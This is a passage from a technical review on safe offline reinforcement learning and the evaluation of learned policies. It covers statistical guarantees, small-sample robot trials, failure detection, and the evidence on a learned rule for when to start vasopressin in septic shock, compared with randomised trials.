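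Later bounds are tighter but have the same problem. The one in Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, gives about 37 for this example. Sharma and colleagues prove that their method loses at most

V_max/(1−γ) · √( ln(C/δ) / N_min )

where C is the number of pairs that reach the threshold. With the 2,238 supported pairs in ICU-Sepsis, this is about 7.3.

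A penalty with a theoretical justification can be just as impractical. One method compared with SPIBB in its experiments subtracts κ/√N from the reward of an action with N records. In the grid experiment, where the largest reward is 1, the theoretical value of κ was 100, but the value that worked was 0.003. At 0.002 the penalty made almost no difference, and at 0.004 the learned policy avoided the goal.

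Researchers therefore set the threshold by hand. The proofs help explain why falling back on the baseline limits the damage, but the evidence that a threshold of 20 or 50 is high enough comes from simulations.

In recent work, Engelen and colleagues try to get more out of the same records by pooling the counts of state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities, for instance when one robot component fails equally often in every position. In two simulated tasks, this gave the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data. But a wrong estimate then affects every pair in the pool, and the worst runs in some tasks fell further below the baseline than with SPIBB. A higher threshold reduced this effect. The method suits engineered systems better than medicine, because a doctor would rarely know that two groups of patients respond identically.

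*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks, but its program keeps collecting new data as it learns. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, a filter that blocks actions considered too dangerous. The paper still describes the data needed for a guarantee as substantial.

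None of these guarantees covers confounding. In the introduction's hypothetical example, treatment looks harmful because doctors mostly treat severe cases. With enough patients, treating and not treating would both pass any count threshold. SPIBB and the decision-point method would then recommend treating nobody, and survival would fall from 69.5% under current practice to 65%.

### A baseline that is unknown or poor

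SPIBB requires the baseline policy's action probabilities, which doctors cannot supply as a formula. Simão and colleagues estimate these probabilities from counts in the records and prove that a guarantee still holds, although the estimation may add a loss. That added loss shrinks with the number of trajectories, not the number of rows.

In the helicopter task, estimating the baseline did little harm with 10,000 records. With 3,000 records, SPIBB beat the true baseline in 58% of runs when it used an estimated baseline, compared with 93% when the baseline was known. Soft-SPIBB beat it in 76%. The estimated baselines were clearly worse than the true one, so falling back on them reduced performance. A "DEFER" answer avoids this loss because the actual clinician takes over.

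A guarantee of doing no worse than current practice is of little use if current practice is bad. Laroche and colleagues varied the quality of the baseline on random problems with 50 states. When the baseline was only slightly better than choosing at random, plain optimisation did better than SPIBB on small datasets, both on average and in the worst runs. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs. Intensive-care doctors are presumably much closer to the near-optimal baseline. For a poor baseline, the test by Thomas and colleagues is more flexible, because the user can set the lowest acceptable value above the baseline's.

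### Who chooses δ

Thomas and colleagues leave δ to the user, and Radi and colleagues write that it should reflect how much risk is reasonable in the domain. Neither paper discusses who should choose it for a hospital, where the patients bear the risk. Most of the experiments use 0.05 by convention. When Laroche and colleagues tuned the test by Thomas and colleagues for their grid, the best compromise was δ = 0.9, or only 10% confidence, so a formal safety test can still guarantee very little.

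The choice of reward also affects how reliably a policy can be evaluated from the data. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) start with the weights a designer proposes for several goals, such as those in taking patients off a ventilator. They then look for the closest weights whose best policy stays near past practice and has a value that can be estimated with confidence from the records. This may prevent a badly specified reward from causing strange behaviour. It also means that limited data can change the goal of treatment, so clinicians should see how far the weights have moved from those proposed.

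The value of δ applies to each decision to adopt a policy separately. A hospital that tests a new candidate every year at δ = 0.05 could have up to a 40% chance of adopting at least one worse policy within ten years, even if every test uses fresh data and all the assumptions hold.

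## Physical robots: what few trials can show, and when to ask for help

The safety tests in the previous case use past records because a hospital can't simply try out a policy on patients. A robotics lab can run the policy and count its successes, but each trial takes time, and someone usually has to put the objects back in place. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting, which is often too few to tell two policies apart.

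### From records to real machines

Gürtler and colleagues trained policies on records from the TriFinger, a three-armed robot, and ran them on real machines. A push succeeded if the cube ended within 2 cm of its target. A lift also had to bring the cube within 22 degrees of its target orientation, so the robot had to flip the cube, grip it and turn it in the air. The lifting records came from 2,400 episodes of 30 seconds each, or 20 hours in total. The researchers gathered matching records in a simulator and used five methods to train policies on both sets.

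The best learned policy did fairly well at pushing, succeeding 87% of the time on hardware, compared with 92% for the control program that produced the best records. The table shows percentage success rates for lifting, averaged over five training runs. "Tuned" means the researchers chose the method's settings using a simulated lifting task.

| Method | Simulation, default | Simulation, tuned | Hardware, default | Hardware, tuned |
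|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that produced the records | 87 | 87 | 66 | 66 |
| Critic-regularised regression | 80 | 84 | 57 | 54 |
| Advantage-weighted actor-critic | 75 | 84 | 24 | 31 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 47 | 80 | 29 | 48 |
| Plain imitation | 64 | 80 | 27 | 28 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three methods limit extrapolation error by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those with high estimated values. After tuning, these three and plain imitation performed similarly in simulation, at 80% to 84%. On hardware they ranged from 28% to 54%, so the simulation results were not enough to identify which would work best.

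Sensor noise does not fully explain the gap, because success in the simulator fell only slowly as the researchers raised the noise to twice the real level. They suspect the gap comes from contact between the soft fingertips and the cube, and from bending in the robot's parts, which the simulator models poorly. Differences between individual robots seem to matter less, since the policies did about as well on a robot that had supplied none of the training data.

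More records did not always help. Critic-regularised regression lifted the cube in 38% of hardware trials after training on half of the good records, but in 17% when the researchers added an equal number of episodes from a weaker, noisier policy. The same kind of addition did no harm in pushing.

These results date from 2023. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) describes a competition on the same problem. Much of the field has since moved to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models mostly learn by imitating human demonstrations, and some then improve through reinforcement learning. Researchers still have to judge the finished policy by counting successes, whatever the training method.

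### Eighteen successes out of twenty

If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, 18 or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, 18 or fewer would be about equally rare.

A second policy that succeeds in 15 of 20 trials has an interval from 51% to 91%. If the two policies were equally good, their seven failures would split at least as unevenly as two and five about 41% of the time. The trials therefore give almost no reason to prefer the first policy. If the true success rates were 90% and 75%, it would take roughly 100 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

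Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 83%. Showing a success rate above 99% at the same confidence level would take nearly 370 trials without a failure.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

If a researcher runs 20 trials without a clear result, then runs ten more and repeats an ordinary statistical test, the risk of a false positive rises. When two policies are equally good, a single test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. Testing at five evenly spaced points as the data come in raises that to about 14%.

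Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. In the version by Snyder and colleagues, called STEP, the evaluator first chooses an acceptable error rate and the largest number of trials they are willing to run. A computer then works out which scores should end the comparison:

1. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the score is the number of successes so far for each policy.
2. For many possible success rates, the program calculates how likely each score would be if the two policies were equally good.
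3. It marks as many scores as possible as stopping points, starting with those least likely between equal policies, while keeping the total risk of a false result within a budget.
4. The budget grows evenly with each pair. With an error rate of 5% and at most 50 pairs, each pair adds 0.1 percentage points.

The evaluator runs trials until the score reaches a stopping point. If the trials run out first, the test is inconclusive, which does not mean that the policies are equally good.

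Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to trials they had already run. In a towel-folding task, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have settled the comparison after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials set beforehand. In a task where a robot put a carrot on a plate, two well-known models succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and STEP was inconclusive. If those were the true rates, they estimate that a reliable comparison would need to allow about 500 trials per policy.

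The method works only when each trial is scored as a success or a failure, and it assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions. Stopping early also gives only a rough estimate of how much better the better policy is, which matters if the new policy costs more to run.

### 1,800 blind trials

The Toyota Research Institute applied such tests on a larger scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers trained networks on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then trained them further on one task at a time. They compared these networks with ones trained only on the single task. They ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and more than 47,000 simulated trials.

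The people running the real trials did not know which policy was in control, and the policies were tested in random order. Before each trial, they matched the objects to a reference image so every policy faced nearly the same starting arrangement. Other staff checked about a quarter of the scoring and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases.

The broadly trained networks did better than single-task networks when results were pooled over tasks. In setting a breakfast table, a broadly trained network given 15% of the task's demonstrations outperformed a single-task network given all of them. Differences on individual tasks were harder to establish. In ordinary conditions, the broadly trained networks were clearly better on only 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks, even with about 200 trials per policy on each. They were clearly better on 10 when the lighting, textures and camera positions were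 unfamiliar.

The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they run too few trials. They also caution against judging a comparison by whether two confidence intervals overlap. For example, 29 successes in 50 trials give an interval from 43% to 72%, and 40 in 50 give 66% to 90%. The intervals overlap, but a direct test shows that two equally good policies would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

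Their own intervals account for chance variation in the trials but not in training. A network trained again on the same data from a different random start can perform differently. Gürtler and colleagues had found this with the program that produced their records. They trained it 20 times in simulation, tested every version on the real robots and kept the best. A comparison of two trained networks is therefore weaker evidence about the methods used to train them than the number of trials suggests.

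### Learning from attempts and corrections

Real trials can also supply new training data. This addresses a weakness of batch learning seen on the simulated robots, where a learner that never acted could not discover which actions it had overvalued. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that alternates between collecting attempts and batch learning. Their method, RECAP, first trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of the target task. After that, it repeats three steps:

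1. **Collect.** The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. **Estimate progress.** A second network, trained on all the data so far, predicts how many more steps the robot will need to finish. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. **Retrain.** The model learns from every recorded action, good or bad, along with a label for whether the action improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold. In use, the model receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went with improvement.

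Suppose the second network predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later predicts 120. The robot has saved 200 − 50 − 120 = 30 steps compared with the first prediction, so the action has an advantage of 30. If the robot had dropped the cup and the new prediction were 260, the advantage would be −110. Operators' corrections always get the positive label, which assumes that the operators are competent.

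The second network learns from what followed each recorded situation and never takes a maximum over untried actions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is less optimal in theory than estimating a value for every action, but they found it simple and highly reliable.

The researchers tested the model on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Adding the robot's own data more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

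The new dataset was small compared with the original training set but large for a physical experiment. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised the number folded per hour by 50%. Each of the two rounds for box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, which would take up to 160 hours of robot time at the ten minutes allowed per box. A single round of new data can leave a policy worse. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, though it had doubled by the end of the second.

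In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. This result applies to one orange shirt in one starting position.

People still had to label the outcomes, reset the scene and step in when needed. The robot also explored little, relying on random variation in its movements and on the operators to find new solutions. This can work when the starting policy is reasonable and a failed attempt only spills coffee, but not when a failed attempt could injure someone.

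### What 96% means over many steps

Suppose a humanoid robot packs car parts with 96% success in a test. The uncertainty in that figure depends on the number of attempts. The 95% confidence interval would be 86% to 99.5% for 48 successes in 50 attempts, and about 95% to 97% for 960 in 1,000.

If 96% is the true success rate for each part and failures are independent, the robot packs 10 parts in a row without a failure 66% of the time, 20 parts 44% of the time and 50 parts 13% of the time. To pack 20 parts in a row 96% of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.8% per part. The calculation treats every failure as final. A robot that detects a dropped part and picks it up again can do much better than these figures, but it can do worse if one bad grip disturbs the next five parts.

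Success also varies widely between tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google DeepMind's own results for Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can control a humanoid's whole body. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 32% of attempts to use a dustpan. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes robots running these models as still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. A high success rate at packing parts is therefore weak evidence of how well the same robot would do a different job.

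### When to ask a person

A robot that can detect when it is likely to fail could stop or ask for help. It is hard to decide how much confidence is enough, because a network can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) addresses this problem for robots that use a language model to choose their next action. The robot uses the model's confidence to build a set of plausible actions, and asks a person for help if the set contains more than one.

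The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, which calibrates confidence scores against cases with known answers. Suppose researchers collect 99 situations, record the model's confidence in the correct action for each, and use the tenth-lowest value as the cutoff. In a new situation of the same kind, the model's confidence in the correct action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of being below the cutoff. The set of all actions that score at or above the cutoff therefore has a 90% chance of containing the correct one, however badly calibrated the original scores were.

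Say the cutoff is 0.25 and a person tells the robot to put a cup away. If the model gives 0.48 to the shelf, 0.37 to the dishwasher and 0.15 to the bin, two options pass the cutoff, so the robot asks for help. If the model gives the shelf 0.80, only the shelf passes, and the robot puts the cup there.

The 90% is an average over all situations, including those when the robot asks for help. If it acts alone half of the time and all the errors occur in that half, 20% of its unaided choices will be wrong. The guarantee fails if new situations differ from the 99, or if the correct action is not among the options.

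Asking for help also interrupts someone. Suppose a robot's own diagnosis of a problem is right half of the time, a person's answer is right 80% of the time, and a wrong diagnosis wastes ten minutes. Asking then saves three minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if the interruption takes up less time than that. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to judge six vision-language models, which interpret images and text. From camera images alone, the models diagnosed failures no more accurately than always guessing the most common cause would. Asking a person raised the accuracy of four models to between 70% and 81%, about the same as the accuracy of the person's answers. But none of the models adjusted how often it asked according to how disruptive asking would be.

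### Detectors trained only on successes

Other failures begin after the robot has started to move, for example when an object slips from its grip. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a detector using only successful runs, since no collection of failures could cover all the ways a robot can fail.

Their best detector learns to turn what the robot observes during successful demonstrations into numbers that look like standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations produce larger numbers, and the sum of their squares is the warning score. The threshold changes during a run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. Some of the successful runs are used to calculate the average score at each point in a run, and the others determine how far above that average the threshold must be for 95% of successful runs to stay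 below the threshold throughout. At most 5% of successful runs should then cause a false alarm.

Xu and colleagues tested several warning scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. With the best score chosen for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. If exactly 5% of successes raised false alarms, 76% would mean that the detector caught 57% of failures. Picking the best score after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic, as with the optimizer's curse.

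The 5% limit holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. When the real robots handled a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, most warning scores led to many more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every run. The successful runs in these conditions were often slow or jerky, so the alarms were partly justified. Setting a new threshold with successful runs from the changed conditions helped, but someone has to collect those runs first.

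Newer detectors look for other signs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that responds to sudden, jerky movements with one that better detects a robot stuck repeating the same action. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses activity inside the robot's own network. On a real stove task, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. In a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm. It caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because those stopped before reaching any situation the detector had learned.

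These counts are uncertain because they come from few trials. The interval for 8 of 11 runs from 39% to 94%, and for one false alarm in 8 it runs from 0.3% to 53%.

Even if the stove rates were exact, most alarms would be false on a robot that seldom fails. In 1,000 attempts with a 4% failure rate, the detector would catch about 29 of the 40 failures and miss 11. It would also stop about 120 of the 960 attempts that would have succeeded, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Undetected failures would drop from 4% of attempts to about 1%, but someone would have to check on the robot 149 times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. It makes sense to set a more sensitive threshold near people or fragile objects than for handling cardboard boxes.

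*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents its detector as one safeguard alongside hardware limits and higher-level supervision. The system also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. An arm over a table can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-step may fall. A patient's treatment can't simply pause either, so a medical policy needs a fallback that keeps making decisions.

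## Vasopressin in septic shock: from a learned rule to randomised trials

The nearest medical equivalent to repeated trials on a robot is a randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance. Such a trial can require thousands of patients, so most learned treatment policies are never tested in one. For one question in sepsis care, when to start the drug vasopressin, there is now both a rule learned from records and a large trial.

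Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and often add vasopressin if the pressure stays low. Guidelines suggest adding it once the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), according to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. This range comes from experience, and practice varies a lot, as Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) note in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, the plan for the trial described below.

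### One decision an hour

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from 3,608 patients with septic shock at five California hospitals, all already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers divided each stay into at most 120 hourly steps, and at each step the rule either starts vasopressin or waits. The state includes the norepinephrine dose, blood pressure, an organ-failure score, and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Choosing between two actions is a much smaller problem than the AI Clinician's choice among 25 dose combinations.

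*OVISS*, a critical review on the intensive-care research website The Bottom Line, lists the rewards. A patient earns 1 point per hour of survival, 3 points when the organ-failure score is about to fall, and 1 point each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. A patient who dies loses 20 points. According to the review, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours therefore gets the same survival score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, since 44 − 20 = 24. The problem remains when rewards are discounted with the study's γ of 0.99. A patient who recovers after 48 hours then gets about 38 points for survival, while one who dies after 120 hours gets about 64, even after the deduction for death.

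The learning method was fitted Q-iteration, with no penalty for choosing actions that doctors had never taken in similar situations. Only 908 of the 3,608 patients had received vasopressin, so the program had at most 908 examples from which to learn the effect of starting the drug.

### Vasopressin for 87% of patients instead of 31%

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the rule on 10,845 other patients, 628 from the same California hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table compares the rule with what clinicians did for the 10,217 patients in the second group. All figures after the first row are medians at the time of starting vasopressin.

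| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Organ-failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule differs most from doctors' practice in who gets vasopressin. Under the rule, nearly three times as many patients would receive it, most of them less ill than those doctors choose to treat.

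Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. In the 628 California patients alone, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

Even with only two actions, few patients were treated exactly as the rule recommended. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the rule recommended. If those 2,362 all belong to the external group, the published totals imply another 509 patients for whom the rule never recommended the drug and doctors never started it. Treatment would then have matched the rule throughout for about 850 of 10,217 patients (8%). That share is far higher than the 25 in 3,855 that Gottesman and colleagues found for their sepsis policy, but the estimate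 still depends on a small and probably unusual minority of patients.

For the second evaluation, Kalimouttou and colleagues marked each hour in which the doctor's decision agreed with the rule. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found an odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.81 for matching versus non-matching care, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.91. If following the rule caused all of this difference, it would reduce a mortality of 40% to about 35%.

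Earlier trials gave little reason to expect a benefit as large as the OVISS estimate. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such studies, advises caution about that estimate and cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Those trials mostly tested whether to use the drug, though, and any benefit might depend on when it is started. In VASST, a trial of 778 patients, vasopressin did not improve survival overall. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, 28-day mortality among the less severely ill patients was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. That fits the learned rule's preference for earlier treatment, but the evidence that the effect differed between less and more severe cases was weak (P = 0.10).

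### How a useless rule can look good

Matching the rule and surviving can go together even if the rule does nothing. Suppose the time at which vasopressin starts has no effect on anyone. What matters is how quickly doctors get the infection itself under control, for example by draining an abscess, and the records do not include this. Mortality is 30% when control is quick and 50% when it is slow. Teams that act quickly on the infection also tend to act quickly on blood pressure, so 65% of the quick cases match the rule, compared with 40% of the slow ones. With 1,000 patients of each kind, the records look like this:

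| | Matched the rule | Died | Did not match | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick control | 650 | 195 (30%) | 350 | 105 (30%) |
| Slow control | 400 | 200 (50%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| All patients | 1,050 | 395 (37.6%) | 950 | 405 (42.6%) |

Within each row above the bottom one, matching makes no difference. In the bottom row, the odds of death are 395/655 with matching care and 405/545 without, an odds ratio of 0.81. The researchers would see only the bottom row, however many patients they had.

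This example was built to reproduce the published figure, so it shows only that confounding could produce such a result. But the missing factor is realistic. Kalimouttou and colleagues list the source of infection and the timing of its control among the factors their models left out, and they suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

Severity of illness can confound comparisons based on the norepinephrine dose at which patients start vasopressin. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, an article from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, reports that patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 28 µg/min had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9 µg/min. But a high norepinephrine dose at that point can mean either that the doctor waited too long or that the patient was very ill from the beginning. After adjustment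 for severity, the number of hours since the onset of shock had no significant association with survival.

### How much confounding would it take?

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which is the strength of confounding needed to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

Because death is common in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. This gives √0.81 = 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted, and an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could remove the association if it were linked to both matching and death by risk ratios of 1.46 each, beyond the factors already adjusted for. Ratios of only about 1.27 would move the upper end of the interval from 0.91 to 1. In the example above, both ratios are about 1.7.

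The researchers also ran tests in which no effect should appear. In one, they checked whether matching the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one, and found no link. This test can reveal some mistakes in the analysis, but it could not detect the effect of quick infection control, which would lower deaths in odd and even hours alike. In a more useful test, they replaced the learned rule with "start two hours after the onset of shock". If alert teams fully explained the learned rule's apparent benefit, this rule should have appeared beneficial too, but it did not (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). However, doctors also start vasopressin early in the sickest patients, which would raise the odds ratio and could hide the advantage of alert teams.

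Treatment that matched any of three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, was associated with higher mortality, so this method does not make every rule look good. But the simple rules call for vasopressin only after signs of severe illness appear, while the learned rule usually does not require those signs.

The result also depended on modelling choices unrelated to patients. With γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 hours instead of 100, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The result was not significant with either two-hour steps or equal weights for the parts of the reward. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care director, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians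 do.

*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) found a similar association for a more cautious rule in a small study of 155 patients. The hospital's protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min and withhold it below that. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high without adherence, with an interval from 1.08 to 4.85.

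The learned rule's median starting dose was 0.20, so at least half of its starts would break this protocol. The two findings are partly compatible, because in about two-thirds of the departures from the protocol, doctors withheld vasopressin at a high dose, where the learned rule would often have started it. But the rule and the protocol conflict for patients below 0.25, and for each, survival was better among patients whose doctors followed it. De Nadal warns that confounding could explain the association.

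### Thirteen hospitals that switched every month

Randomisation removes this problem because the treatment no longer depends on anything about the patient. In the notation of the introduction, P(u | s, a) equals P(u | s) for any unrecorded factor u.

The VASSPR trial randomised whole hospitals. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two strategies, with the starting strategy chosen at random for each hospital. Under one strategy, nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and under the other they waited until 0.4. Patients stayed with the strategy in force when they first received a vasopressor for septic shock. Because every hospital used both strategies, differences between hospitals could not favour either one, and switching monthly limited the influence of seasons. Doctors could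 overrule the threshold for any patient. Everyone knew which strategy was in use, but this matters less than usual because the main outcome was death within 28 days.

Peltan and colleagues expected 2,050 patients. When enrolment closed in July 2025, there were 3,959, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026). Survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery were similar under both strategies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with the early start. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports no advantage in mortality or other outcomes from the earlier start.

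VASSPR tested a simple threshold, not the learned rule. Its result is still relevant to the rule because its two thresholds were further apart than the median norepinephrine doses in OVISS, which were 0.20 µg/kg/min for the rule and 0.37 for clinicians. If starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose mainly explained the rule's apparent success, the trial should have had a good chance of showing some benefit.

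The rule's value could lie in choosing the right hour for each patient. It takes account of lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began, and its starting doses varied widely, so no fixed threshold can test this possibility. The rule treats 87% of patients, so it is not very selective about who gets the drug, and any further benefit would have to come mostly from the timing. The evidence for good timing comes from the same records, with the same possible confounding.

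The trial could also have missed a modest effect. With 3,959 patients and a mortality near 33%, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about four percentage points, ignoring the small loss of power from randomising hospitals instead of patients. In the original plan, about 30% of patients would never need enough norepinephrine to reach even the lower threshold, so the strategy could not help them. If mortality fell by five points among the other 70%, as the OVISS odds ratio would suggest, the overall difference would be 3.5 points, which the trial would have had about a two in three chance of detecting. A large benefit from starting early now looks unlikely, but a reduction in mortality of one or two points remains possible.

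The same pattern has appeared with the related question of whether to start vasopressors before patients have received all their fluids. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reviews two large trials that found no survival benefit, along with observational studies that had conflicting results. It presents confounding by severity as the best explanation for why the observational studies disagree.

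### The price of an answer

The number of patients needed in each arm of a trial follows from the two mortality rates, p₁ and p₂. For 80% power and a 5% significance level, it is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The squared difference in the denominator makes small effects very expensive.

| Fall in mortality | Patients per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 32% | 560 | 1,120 |
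| 40% to 36% | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 40% to 38% | 9,300 | 18,600 |

The last row corresponds to the pooled risk ratio of 0.95 from earlier vasopressin trials. A trial would need to be more than four times as large as VASSPR to confirm an effect of that size.

These figures assume that everyone gets the assigned treatment. If the new policy changes the care of only 80% of the patients in its arm, a four-point benefit shrinks to 3.2 points on average, and each arm needs about 3,600 patients. A learned rule has this problem even if doctors always follow it, because for some patients it recommends what the doctor would have done anyway.

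A second trial, at the Cleveland Clinic, has a planned enrolment of 300 patients. *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes software in the electronic health record that randomises patients to an early or a standard start. This trial also tests a threshold based on the norepinephrine dose instead of a learned rule. With 150 patients per arm, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in mortality from 40% to 25%. But its main purpose is to find out whether the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. A trial of a learned rule would also need its groups to be treated differently, since the rule cannot change outcomes if doctors ignore its recommendations.

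VASSPR kept costs down by running within routine care. Most of its data came from existing hospital records, and the ethics board waived individual consent, partly because both thresholds were within normal practice and doctors kept control. A rule that gives vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as usual might not qualify for a waiver so easily.

### Silent trials and other steps before randomisation

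Zhao describes the kinds of evidence between a retrospective result and routine use as a ladder. One useful step is a silent trial, in which the program runs on live patient data but nobody treating the patients sees its recommendations. Bad advice therefore can't harm patients, and a few hundred patients are enough to reveal many practical faults.

A silent trial of the OVISS rule could check how the timing of data affects its recommendations. Kalimouttou and colleagues averaged all the measurements taken within an hour, but at the bedside doctors would need a recommendation before the hour was over. Lactate results may also arrive late. Researchers could measure how often missing or late results change the recommendation, and doctors could review the cases where the recommendation differed most from the treating team's decision.

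A silent trial tests whether the program works as intended and measures how many decisions it would change, which helps determine the size of a later trial. It cannot show whether the rule saves lives, because doctors treat patients as before. Survival among patients whose treatment happens to match the rule is therefore confounded, as it was in the old records.

After that, doctors might see the recommendations for a small number of patients and remain free to reject them. This would show how often they follow the advice and why they reject it, before a randomised trial measures the effect on patients. For lower-risk decisions, a policy may keep learning during the trial, as in the Oralytics case.

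### The case for not waiting

Every step takes time, and about four in ten patients in the OVISS study died in hospital. Doctors already have to decide when to start vasopressin, and the guideline range was never based on a trial of timing. One could argue that a rule supported by data from 10,845 patients is at least as good a basis for that decision as habit, particularly when the drug is familiar and a doctor can overrule the recommendation.

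Expected values can support this argument. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new rule lowers mortality by four percentage points and a 70% chance that it raises it by one. The expected reduction in mortality is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 percentage points, which would be a reason to use the rule for a patient who needs treatment tonight. If the benefit is real, waiting for a trial of 4,600 patients would also mean about 92 deaths among the 2,300 patients in the control arm that the new rule would have prevented.

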